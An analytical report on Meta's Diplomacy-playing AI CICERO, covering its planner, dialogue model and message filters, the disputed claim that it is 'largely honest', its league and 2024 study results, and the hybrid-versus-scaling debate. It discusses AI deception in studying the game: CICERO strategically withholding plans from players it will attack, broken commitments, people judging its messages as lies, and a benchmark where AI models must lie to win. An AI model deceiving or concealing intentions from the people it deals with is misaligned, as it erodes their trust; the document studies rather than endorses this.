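# How Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI CICERO was received: hybrid AI, the limits of the result, and safety concerns

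## What Meta built, tested and claimed in 2022

CICERO is an AI program that plays the board game Diplomacy, which includes persuading other players. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it on 22 November 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that CICERO had entered an online league, negotiated with people in ordinary English and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No earlier program had played the full game at a human level. People then argued about whether the result favoured AI built from separately designed parts over ever larger language models, how much forty fast games can prove, and the risks of persuasive software.

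### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power in 1901 (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and move armies and fleets around a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, which count towards winning and limit how many units a player can keep. A player who holds 18 of them, a majority, wins outright. Usually nobody does, and a scoring rule divides the points. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), from the same team, describe these rules in their *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

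The combat rule makes players negotiate. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender. But a unit can spend its turn supporting another unit's move, including another player's. Suppose a French army in Belgium attacks a German army in Holland. The attack fails if France acts alone, but succeeds two against one if the English fleet in the North Sea supports it. So France needs England's help, and England will want to know what it gets in return.

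Players strike these bargains in private, one pair at a time, and then all seven submit their orders simultaneously. There are "no binding agreements", as Meta put it in a beginner's guide to the game. England can promise the fleet and send it elsewhere, and France learns of this only when the orders are revealed. This version, in which players can freely exchange private messages, is called full-press Diplomacy. Most earlier AI research had used no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot communicate.

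Programs had become superhuman at chess and Go largely by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can lead to a strategy that nobody beats on average. Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, because a program that has only played copies of itself may pick up habits that confuse human allies. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this problem in Diplomacy without language, where a self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several humans. Noam Brown, one of the project's lead researchers, expected success to take a decade when he started work on it in 2019, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news report.

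### One turn, step by step

CICERO is a hybrid system in which a planning module chooses moves, a dialogue model writes messages, and a set of filters screens those messages before they reach other players. The human data came from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, a site for playing Diplomacy online. Of those games, 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That was small even in 2022; *Notes on Meta’s Diplomacy-playing AI* compares it with GPT-3, from 2020, which had 175 billion.

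At the start of a turn, a neural network trained to imitate webDiplomacy players predicts each player's orders from the board and CICERO's conversations. On its own, this network is easily misled by messages. Brown and colleagues show a position in which it put the probability of England convoying an army to Norway at about 94%. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead, the network put the probability of Belgium at 85%, though England had made no such agreement. In human games, people tend to send that kind of thanks only after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat it as evidence of one.

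The planning module corrects for this by also weighing what each player stands to gain. Its algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player *i* looks for the policy that maximises

U(π_i) = u(π_i, π_others) − λ · D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

A policy π assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. The first term, u, is the player's expected share of the final score under that policy, given what everyone else does. CICERO's estimates of u come from self-play, with a penalty that kept the play close to human habits. τ is the imitation network's prediction, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from τ and is zero when they match.

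λ sets the penalty for departing from what a human would probably do after the same conversation. When λ is large, the module predicts that players will do what people usually do after such a talk, and when it is near zero, that they will do whatever benefits them most, regardless of what they said. CICERO uses a range of λ values for its forecasts, which in effect allows for the other player either sticking to the conversation or dropping it for a gain. The procedure doesn't label any message as a lie, but it gives a promise less weight if keeping it would leave the speaker worse off.

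In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France and proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts an English attack with about 90% probability and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

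The module uses its predictions to form an intent, which consists of the orders CICERO currently plans for itself and a set of orders for the player it is about to address. Out of the orders that player might plausibly give, the module picks the ones that help CICERO most.

Next the dialogue model writes a message to fit the intent. If CICERO is France and the plan has England helping it into Burgundy, the message might ask "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?", an example from Meta's main announcement, *CICERO* (2022). The language model does not have to work out that Burgundy is a good idea. In a Reddit exchange in December 2022, a user called ClayStep credited the language model with finding good moves for human players, and Meta's team replied from its MetaAI_Official account that the planning side had found them.

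Intents made CICERO's messages more consistent with its plan. Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan when the model was given intents, 83% when it was not, and 76% when it was given neither intents nor the board.

Filters then screen the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers catch nonsense such as wrong place names, miscounted armies and non sequiturs, and in the live games they rejected 53% of the messages they screened. Two more filters, which bear on the question of honesty, compare each message with CICERO's plan and its interests. CICERO sends the messages that pass. It plans again and generates a new intent after each message it sends or receives, so the plan can change several times within one negotiation period.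 When time runs out, CICERO plays its latest plan.

CICERO's messages have only a weak effect on that final move. CICERO picks the orders *a* with the highest value of u(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), where u(*a*) is the expected score, τ(*a*) is the probability that a human in its seat would give those orders after the same conversations, and λ is 0.003. If the imitation network rates the expected move 100 times more likely than an alternative, the expected move gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, over that alternative. CICERO still picks the alternative if its expected score is more than 1.4 percentage points higher, in a game where an equal share is 14.3 points. Brown and colleagues note that the term still made CICERO prefer consistency with the dialogue when several moves looked about equally good. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the low value so that CICERO could deviate when the most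 likely human move was a poor one.

### What the honesty claim rests on

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Critics later disputed this description.

To learn how messages relate to plans, the dialogue model needed human messages labelled with the plan behind each one. The team trained a separate model to infer which orders a conversation pointed to, and used those orders as the labels. Because players lie, labelling messages with the sender's actual next orders would have taught the dialogue model that an offer of support sometimes goes with an attack. To keep suspected lies out of the labelling model's training data, the team gave every turn a "lie score", based on how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint like "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns that scored highest. On 194 hand-labelled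 test messages, the finished labelling model's labels included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version. Discarding the suspected lies accounted for the last four percentage points of the gain.

Meta trained CICERO's dialogue model on the whole collection, including the lies, but usually paired a lie with the orders the liar had claimed to be planning.

During play, the planning module supplies the intent, and CICERO's half of the intent is always the move it is planning at that moment. Brown confirmed this on 8 December 2022, when the team took questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that by talking about its real plans, an agent may reveal them to the player it is about to attack.

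The dialogue model's messages do not always match its intent, so one filter looks for contradictions. It compares how likely CICERO's planned move appears before and after a candidate message, and blocks the message if the likelihood drops too far. The filter's reported recall is 65%, meaning that it caught 13 of the 20 contradictory messages that experts had found among 1,013. That figure is less reliable than it looks because 20 is a small sample and the team used the same messages to set the filter's threshold.

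The other filter protects CICERO's interests. For each of eight candidate messages, the planning module estimates how the recipient would respond and how that would change CICERO's expected score. If the estimated scores differ enough, CICERO drops the worst three messages and picks at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this happens about 15% of the time. A message that warns a victim of an attack will tend to score badly, so CICERO can keep a plan quiet without writing anything false about it. Brown wrote on Reddit that CICERO "might strategically withhold details of its plans from that player".

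*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another of the researchers, as saying that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab". This fits the design fairly well at the moment CICERO sends a message, but less well afterwards. The next round of planning may find a better move, and then only the small λ term holds CICERO to what it said. What it says about later turns is even less tied to its plans, because the planning module works out intents only for the current turn, and a model that imitates humans fills in the rest.

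### Forty games in a league

CICERO played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 in a Blitz league on webDiplomacy.net, a fast format with five minutes for each negotiation period. Emily Dinan explained on Reddit that the team had first aimed for games with a day per turn, but a single game can take months and the team could not collect enough of them. Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, which mixed newcomers with people who had done well in other tournaments. Over 72 hours of play, CICERO sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents, who had not been told that they were facing an AI in those games.

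Games stopped at the end of 1908, and each player then scored in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held. CICERO averaged 25.8%. Meta stressed in its publicity that this was more than double the opponents' average of 12.4%, which is true but slightly flattering, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and CICERO's high score therefore lowers its opponents' average. An equal share would have been 14.3%, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

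Brown and colleagues list every player's average score. CICERO ranks tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it played only one game, so a single lucky result could have put them there. It ranks fourth among the 46 players, itself included, who played more than one game, which is the basis for the "top 10%" claim. Among the 19 with five or more games it came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament that ranked its 21 entrants on their best three games.

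The team also measured how often conversation led to joint action by counting the times one player supported another's move and the other player made it. CICERO was involved in 2.6 of these per game and the human players in 3.5. The orders CICERO planned before any conversation would have produced 2.1, so the conversations helped, though people coordinated better with each other.

### Meta's claims and the researchers' caveats

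Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, called CICERO "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI" on Meta's project page. In a shorter press statement, *CICERO* (2022), Meta spoke of "the beginning of a new era" and suggested that the technology could lead to assistants that teach someone a new skill over a long conversation, video-game characters that plan and converse like people, and agents that negotiate on their users' behalf. Brown's example was an assistant that haggles over the price of a plane ticket. These promises were about the technology behind CICERO, and Meta said plainly that CICERO itself was "only capable of playing Diplomacy".

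Some of Meta's claims about the game are harder to reconcile with the research. According to Meta, people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The support counts do not measure preference directly, but if anything they suggest that people favoured other humans. Meta also wrote that CICERO can recognise that it will need a particular player later in the game and then try to win that player's favour. Yet Bakhtin and colleagues state that CICERO reasoned about dialogue "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn" and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game. It could still produce friendly talk about next year, because humans do.

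Their other caveats are about the messages, some of which misdescribed the board, contradicted CICERO's own plans or were bad strategy. In one test game CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, had to point out that CICERO had suggested it. Because an intent can express only orders, CICERO also had little control over when to ask a question, explain itself or deliberately reveal information.

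Bakhtin and colleagues expected slower formats to be harder for CICERO because players negotiate in more detail. Dinan added on Reddit that people would have more time to question the bot about its mistakes, which could lead it to make more.

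## Did CICERO support hybrid AI over scaling?

When Meta announced CICERO, many AI researchers expected most further progress to come from larger models, more data and more computation, a view known as the scaling hypothesis. CICERO combined a small language model with a lot of hand-built structure, and critics of the hypothesis quickly cited it as support for their view.

### Marcus and Davis's argument

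Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the fullest case for hybrid AI in an essay on 25 November 2022, three days after Meta announced CICERO. In the essay, which Communications of the ACM republished, they called the results "genuinely impressive" and asked what kind of system had produced them.

Their first premise is that people fixed much of CICERO's structure before training began. Many well-known systems use one large network to turn data into an answer, but CICERO was "heavily prestructured, in advance of any learning or training", with separate modules for separate jobs. Meta's researchers chose the modules and what each would pass to the next.

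The training data also took a lot of human work. Besides the webDiplomacy games and a language model already trained on billions of words, the team used thousands of expert judgements on the quality of messages from an early version of CICERO. It also built datasets to fix particular faults, including one of invalid messages for training a filter and others to address CICERO's tendency to miscount units and its trouble with negation.

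CICERO also ties messages to orders in the game's formal notation, such as NTH S BEL, which orders a fleet in the North Sea to support a unit in Belgium. Marcus and Davis consider this neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

The last premise is that CICERO's designers built in some knowledge of conversation and lying. One example is the lie score, in which a likely complaint on the next turn counts as a sign of a lie. So the system did not have to learn from raw text that people sometimes say one thing and do another.

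This premise seems the weakest of the four. Meta used the knowledge about lying to clean the training data, and CICERO has no explicit concept of a lie while it plays. Marcus and Davis themselves point out that it manages without representing thoughts such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland", which human players presumably have constantly. A more thoroughly symbolic system would have represented them.

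Marcus and Davis concluded that CICERO was "hardly a poster child" for simply making models bigger. It also did not fit the idea of end-to-end learning, in which one general algorithm learns everything with little initial structure. They wrote that, if CICERO is any guide, machine learning may prove even more valuable inside highly structured systems, some of them neurosymbolic.

Marcus and Davis considered only "some aspects" of CICERO neurosymbolic, and they doubted that the details would carry over to other tasks. Human players could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400 or a new rule for air forces. CICERO would probably need retraining almost from scratch, and the new training data would not exist until people had played another 125,000 games or so. Marcus and Davis contrasted this with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess entirely by playing against itself, which researchers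 could retrain for a 20×20 Go board with very little new human labour.

That comparison complicates their own conclusion, since the program with less built-in human knowledge adapts more easily. They expected the general approach to be useful elsewhere, for instance in negotiating a team's work schedule, but thought that little of the specific architecture might carry over.

### The reply from the scaling side

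Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis, saw CICERO as support for scaling instead. In June 2020, when programs still struggled with Diplomacy even without messages, he had predicted that adding natural language could not make the game much harder, given how fast language models were improving. CICERO appeared less than two and a half years later, far sooner than Brown, who was working on the problem, had expected. Branwen asked why, if the hybrid view explains CICERO so well, the forecast had come from him and not from Marcus.

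He also disputed the description of the system. Most of CICERO's parts are trained networks, and people directly designed mainly the search algorithm, the filter thresholds and the connections between parts. A language model of CICERO's size would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier. The team fine-tuned its models on 128 to 256 GPUs, and CICERO needed eight GPUs and 80 processor cores to play. On this view, the hand-built parts became useful only after a great deal of scaling.

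Branwen doubted that the separate modules were critical, noting that the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. This part of his reply is less convincing. In the league games, the nonsense classifiers alone rejected more than half of the messages they screened, so his figure probably measures something narrower. Also, without the planner, messages could easily mislead the network that predicts orders.

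Branwen's more general objection was that no result can count against the hybrid argument. Someone can always improve even a very good large model a little by attaching hand-built parts, and then credit the parts. A few years later, a larger and simpler model outperforms the combination, and the cycle repeats. Branwen would have counted CICERO as a win for neurosymbolic AI only if Meta could have built it with 2015 technology.

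That bar seems too high. Marcus and Davis argued that machine learning may do more inside a structure, not that structure can replace modern machine learning, and a Diplomacy program built with 2015 technology wouldn't test that claim. But Branwen is right that it is easy to explain a result after the fact, and that the interesting question is whether the hand-built parts stay useful as models grow.

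Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who debated this with Branwen, thought the charge of explaining everything and predicting nothing applied to both sides. CICERO combines its components cleverly and also uses a lot of computation, so either side can credit its success to the ingredient it favours. Separately, Holtman liked hybrids because engineers can test and inspect a system more easily when its parts pass each other readable information. Branwen disagreed with that too. He expected larger models to become easier to interpret, and saw little point in making a system safe if a stronger one would soon replace it.

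Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has played Diplomacy online, leaned towards Marcus. He thought how Meta's team had built CICERO mattered more than who had forecast the date. That seems right on the question of design. Branwen's forecast is evidence that he understood the pace of progress, but someone can correctly predict when a problem will be solved and still be wrong about what solving it will require. CICERO barely changed Mowshowitz's overall view of AI, though, and it is hard to see why one program for one board game should have changed anyone's view much.

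### Language models without CICERO's planner

CICERO's success shows that a hybrid design was enough in 2022, but not that it was necessary. Testing that would mean seeing how well a general language model plays without the purpose-built planner. In the days after the announcement, one AI commentator expected a more general model to manage without the added components within a year or two.

The first attempt to come close was Richelieu, which Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built around general language models such as GPT-4. It used no human Diplomacy games for training and had no separate search algorithm. The language model itself followed fixed steps each turn. It classified the other players as friends or enemies, set a sub-goal, compared the sub-goal with similar situations in a memory of past games, negotiated, and chose its orders. Richelieu filled that memory by playing against itself.

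Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu against CICERO in games that allowed messages, splitting the seven powers between copies of the two programs. With four Richelieus and three CICEROs, each Richelieu won 6.8% of games on average and each CICERO won 6.0%. With three Richelieus and four CICEROs, the averages were 6.7% and 6.1%. These rates are low because more than half the games had no outright winner. The results are closer to a tie than a victory for Richelieu, since the four identical Richelieu copies ranged from 6.2% to 7.4%, a wider spread than the gap between the two programs.

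The results were more informative when Guan and colleagues removed the added steps. In games with three of their agents against four CICEROs, GPT-4 on its own won 0.4% of the time, and in 94.6% of games it lost all its supply centres or another player won. Asking it to model the other players raised its win rate to only 0.7%. Adding sub-goals raised it to 3.3%, the negotiation steps to 3.8%, memory to 5.2% and self-play to 6.7%. So a general model of that generation could roughly match CICERO, but only with a lot of structure around it. That structure was mostly instructions and stored experience, which made it much more portable than CICERO's. Guan and colleagues did not test Richelieu against people.

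Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, instead trained a language model to choose moves directly. They used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and only no-press Diplomacy, which has no negotiation, so the comparison with CICERO covered only how each system chose moves. A player with many units can face up to 10^64 combinations of orders, so DipLLM picks an order for one unit at a time from a list of candidates, taking into account the orders it has already given to other units.

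DipLLM has no planner when it plays, but a planner supplied its lessons. Xu and colleagues had an older Diplomacy program, DipNet, play games, and then used a search algorithm from the same family as CICERO's to work out how good the moves were. They trained the language model towards this policy:

π*(a | s) ∝ exp{β log τ(a | s) + Q(s, a)}

Here *s* is the position, *a* is a full set of orders and Q is the expected reward from search. The trade-off is the same as in CICERO's planner. β plays the role of λ, and DipNet, which had learned from human games, supplies τ. DipLLM uses search to generate its training data rather than to choose moves during the game.

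In a pool of Diplomacy programs, all with search switched off, DipLLM averaged 23.0% of the points and CICERO 20.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as CICERO. They also report that DipLLM stayed ahead when they switched CICERO's search back on, though its lead looks small. In games against CICERO, DipLLM without search averaged 16.7% of the points, a little above an equal share of 14.3%, but won only 13.1% of games. Adding a small amount of search raised DipLLM's score to 20.2%, so planning during the game still helped.

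Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained language model scored 0.2% when it had to choose all its orders at once, and training it in that format only raised this to 0.8%. When it chose orders for one unit at a time, it scored 9.9% without training and 29.4% with it. Xu and colleagues also ran a pool with three general-purpose models that had no Diplomacy training. DipLLM took 60.7% of the points, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both did far better than GPT-4o, but DipLLM, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with lessons from a search algorithm, still beat them easily.

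### General-purpose models in the full game

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far of play without Diplomacy-specific training. The team wrote a harness, a program that connects a language model to the game, and had more than a dozen general-purpose models play with messages. The models had no search algorithm, and each wrote its own messages and chose its own orders.

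The harness was ordinary hand-written code that handled routine tasks but did not evaluate plans. It turned the board into text, listed every legal order, and calculated each unit's nearest enemies and the shortest paths to supply centres. It also kept a private diary for the model and a record of its relationships with other players. If the model returned an invalid order, the harness let it try again before substituting a default.

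In the main benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Duffy and colleagues scored the models on how long they survived, how many supply centres they held and, if they won, how early. Larger models generally did better, though the small ones could still complete games. Even so, between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid. Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning emerges from large-scale language modelling without special training or architecture.

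That gives the scaling side some support, but the opponents were weak. None of the models in the benchmark faced CICERO or human players, so their scores can't be compared with CICERO's league result. An agent can improve steadily against Devstral-Small and still play far worse than a good human. The study does show that a single general model can negotiate and play a whole game, which GPT-4 without added structure had done very badly in Richelieu's tests.

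Instructions made a large difference too. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, at first ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, which usually wastes a turn. Increasingly aggressive prompts cut this to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. The prompts contained basic advice, such as supporting your own attacks first. Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded most to better prompts, as one would expect if hand-built help mainly makes up for weakness in the model. But stronger models may benefit as well. According to Every's *To improve LLMs, coach them like athletes in an arena*, a follow-up on the same project, GPT-5's performance "jumped" under an aggressive prompt.

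Separating talk from planning may also have advantages of its own. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With messages, the gap nearly vanished. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its friends. CICERO's designers had guarded against a similar problem by letting conversations only weakly influence its final move. With 20 games per model, this evidence is suggestive at best, and o3's restraint might be desirable outside a board game.

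Whether this evidence counts for or against hybrid AI depends on how "hybrid" is defined. Marcus and Davis treated the mapping from sentences to formal orders as neurosymbolic, and by that standard all these agents are partly neurosymbolic, because each has code that handles formal orders. If a hybrid must use a purpose-built planner during play, DipLLM and the models in Duffy and colleagues' harness don't qualify, and Richelieu is a borderline case because its planner is written mostly in prompts. The hybrid view is nearly impossible to refute under the broad definition, as Branwen complained, but it is testable under the narrow one, and DipLLM's results already count against it for the game without messages. The question remains open for the full game because no recent general-purpose model has been tested against CICERO or strong human players with little more than the rules and legal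 orders supplied.

Work from 2026 has pursued both approaches. In *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026) add the kind of structure that Marcus and Davis noticed CICERO lacked. Their agents build explicit models of the other players and use them to predict what those players intend when they join or leave a coalition. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current AI models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to avoid detection. The models coordinated elaborate bluffs and uncovered each other's plots, but Patel found them limited in long-horizon strategy, the part of Diplomacy that Meta had built CICERO's planner to handle.

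## How much the league result proved

Both sides of the argument about scaling accepted that CICERO had played Diplomacy well, but other readers asked how much its league result could prove. Turns lasted five minutes, the opponents did not know they were facing a program, and most of them played only one or two of the forty games. In 2024 an outside team ran new games that settled part of that question.

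### Short, anonymous games

The short turns probably helped CICERO. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that online Diplomacy rewards people who talk a lot, because a detailed message suggests the sender wants to keep working with the recipient. A person with five minutes to write to six opponents has to neglect someone. People also tend to go quiet with the player they are about to attack, which gives the attack away. CICERO could write long messages to everyone, including whoever it attacked next.

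Meta's data fit this account. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of webDiplomacy players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so they made CICERO send more messages than the people it had learned from. For the first two years of each game, it tried to write to every player at the start of every turn. Each of its conversations ran on a separate machine.

CICERO was under some time pressure, although Mowshowitz thought it suffered essentially none. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, and the team left out planning for later turns partly to save time. Slower games would ease that pressure, but they would also give people longer to notice CICERO's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected time pressure was one reason these mistakes did not give CICERO away as an AI. No opponent suggested during a game that it might be one, and only one mentioned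 a suspicion afterwards. Marcus and Davis, in Communications of the ACM, thought humans "may still dominate" in longer versions of the game.

Anonymity also helped CICERO. Players could not see each other's usernames, so nobody carried a reputation from one game to the next. Fear of revenge normally protects people in Diplomacy, since some players who are betrayed spend the rest of the game making sure the traitor loses. CICERO mostly didn't bother with revenge and played whatever looked best from the new position. Its opponents assumed that it might retaliate as a human would, so it was protected without having to give up better moves to take revenge. Mowshowitz expected this advantage to disappear once people could recognise the program.

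His evidence was a video of one game in which a human played Russia against six bots. Russia got into serious trouble early, but from about 1904 the player started considering what a bot would do, worried less about retaliation, and recovered. One game doesn't prove much, but Meta had seen a related problem in its earlier experiments without dialogue, where several people said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason for not telling the league players which games included an AI.

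The fixed ending in 1908 may have helped CICERO too. Betraying an ally works better near the end, when the victim has little time to respond, and Mowshowitz thought many people realise this too late. He did not expect CICERO to do well at a world championship with full-length turns, though he would not have been shocked if further work had fixed that.

### What forty games can establish

Brown and colleagues give no margin of error for CICERO's average league score of 25.8%, but their simulated games allow a rough estimate. In one set of 280 games, CICERO averaged 32.0%, plus or minus 1.7 points. If that margin is a standard error, and league scores varied about as much from game to game, the standard error over 40 games would be

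1.7 × √(280 / 40) ≈ 4.5 points

Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 17% to 35%. Even the bottom of that range is above an equal share of 14.3%, so forty games are enough to show that CICERO was better than the average player in this league, but not how much better.

CICERO's rank is less certain than its score. Of the three repeat players who scored higher, one had played only two games, another four and the third eleven. Even for the third player, the standard error of the average score would be almost nine points on the same assumptions, so it is impossible to tell whether that player was stronger than CICERO.

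The percentage also depends on which players are included. CICERO was in the top 9% of players with at least two games, the top 11% of those with at least five, and the top 12% of everyone. Meta's "top 10%" is therefore true of the first group, which Meta chose, but slightly overstates CICERO's rank in the other two. None of these figures is strong evidence of how CICERO compares with the best human players, because the field was very uneven, with 14 of the 82 opponents scoring nothing.

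*An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, a 2022 article in The Conversation, said that around 10% of CICERO's human opponents beat it. The league ranking doesn't show that, because it compares average scores from different sets of games. Many people ranked below CICERO may have finished ahead of it in a game they shared. But the article was right that the league result was not superhuman in the way AI results in chess and Go had been.

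### Did CICERO win by talking?

A good score does not show that CICERO won by negotiating. Jonathan Gratch, who researches negotiating software at the University of Southern California, called the work impressive in USC ICT's news report but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed, as opposed to the planning. He pointed out that experts had judged about 10% of CICERO's messages inconsistent with its plan or the board, which he said "suggests it's saying a lot of crap."

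The two experts judged 92.9% of the messages consistent with CICERO's plan and 87.3% consistent with the state of the board. They considered 37.3% to be of notably higher quality than an average human would write.

Gratch's reading is a little harsh, because the messages had not yet been filtered and the experts had picked the situations for being interesting. In a separate test, the nonsense filters caught 83% of bad messages. If they caught the same share of the 13 or so messages in every hundred that misdescribed the board, about two would get through. The filters rejected about half of all messages in the league, so some 45 good ones would get through as well. On that rough calculation, one in twenty of the messages CICERO sent was wrong about the board. It sent about 130 messages per game, so its opponents would have received around six wrong ones between them.

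Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games that bear on Gratch's question. CICERO averaged 32.0% against six programs that imitated human players, while a version that sent no messages averaged 13.7%. The content of the messages hardly seemed to matter, though. When the team removed the intents and all the filters, CICERO sent more messages of lower quality and scored 35.5%. A setting that made it send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%.

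Friendly messages won the imitators over easily because, in human games, players who exchange many such messages usually treat each other well. The imitators had learned to respond to the messages themselves. Brown and colleagues concluded that such opponents may not be a reliable test of dialogue.

Against six copies of CICERO, the talkative setting scored 15.7%, which was within the margin of error of an equal share. A version that neither sent messages nor considered them scored 10.5%. Ignoring conversation therefore lowered CICERO's score to about a quarter below an equal share, even though messages barely influenced its opponents. People are probably harder to win over by sending more messages than the imitators were, and easier to influence than CICERO. The simulations do not show where between the two they fall.

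### The games of 2024

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure CICERO's communication separately from its results. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of CICERO in the other seats. Negotiation periods lasted ten minutes. The players knew that bots were present but not which powers the bots controlled.

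CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, which is less lopsided than it sounds because it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, CICERO would have won about 14 games, and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about 1%. It won from 20% of its seats, while humans won from 6% of theirs. For each of the seven powers, CICERO also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans who played that power. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). The humans played France, the easiest power, more than any other, so the assignment of powers probably didn't cause their defeat.

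These results weaken but don't refute the argument that CICERO needed five-minute turns and unsuspecting opponents. Ten-minute turns are still fast, and the games still had a fixed end, after 14 movement turns. The bots also usually outnumbered the people, and two humans who recognise five bots can't do much about it. Mowshowitz had in mind a game where six humans recognise one bot and can attack it together. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that the wins strongly suggest "super-human strategy". That seems too strong for 24 games against forum players, even though some were top players.

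People got better at identifying CICERO as a game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. Players who had met CICERO before did better than those who had not.

The final F-score is less impressive than it looks. About two-thirds of each human's opponents were bots, so a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8 by the usual formula. The advantage of returning players is better evidence that people could learn to recognise CICERO.

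#### Games between bots

To test whether talk helped CICERO win, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games without human players. In each game, three copies of CICERO could send messages and four could not. The three either used ordinary English, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games.

The power CICERO played affected its results far more than its messages did. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 supply centres. The best message condition, with only messages about game actions, gained it 0.2 compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

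This fits the view that CICERO won mainly through its moves, but it is weak evidence about games with people. CICERO was talking to copies of itself, which Meta had already found hard to influence. The comparison was also with random messages rather than silence. The interval includes gains of up to 0.9 centres, which would be useful in a game where an equal share is just under five.

#### Persuasion and broken promises

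The games with people provide better evidence about communication. Before each negotiation, the humans entered their planned moves, and the team recorded CICERO's plans from its intents. A parser then translated the messages into a formal notation so the team could compare what players said with what they did.

A message counted as successful persuasion if it suggested an order that the recipient had not planned but then gave. A commitment counted as broken if the sender did not give the promised order, whatever the reason. The humans also marked each message they received as truthful or a lie.

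| | Sent by CICERO | Sent by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to persuade a human that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages to humans that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that humans took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

CICERO persuaded people about half as often as other humans did, and it broke its word about half as often per message. This does not look like the behavior of the expert liar some critics described, yet people distrusted CICERO twice as much.

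The persuasion gap is probably real, but some of it may come from CICERO's design. The planner chooses suggestions partly because the recipient is already likely to follow them, and a suggestion that matches someone's existing plan cannot count as persuasion. People who suspect they are talking to a bot may also listen to it less than the league players did.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Experts who checked 4,792 messages agreed with only 20 of the 39 broken commitments the detector had flagged, a precision of 0.51, and found eight it had missed. Some errors came from the parser. When Italy promised a move if a unit was forced out of Serbia, the parser misread this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also can't recognise false offers of alliance, and humans often lie about their relationships, so it may well undercount human deception. Measuring broken commitments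 per message, however, makes talkative players look more reliable, and CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for humans.

People's judgments about which messages were lies reflect their suspicion rather than the senders' honesty. Recipients labeled 162 of the messages between humans as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as deliberate lies. In the survey after the games, 45% of responses agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs.

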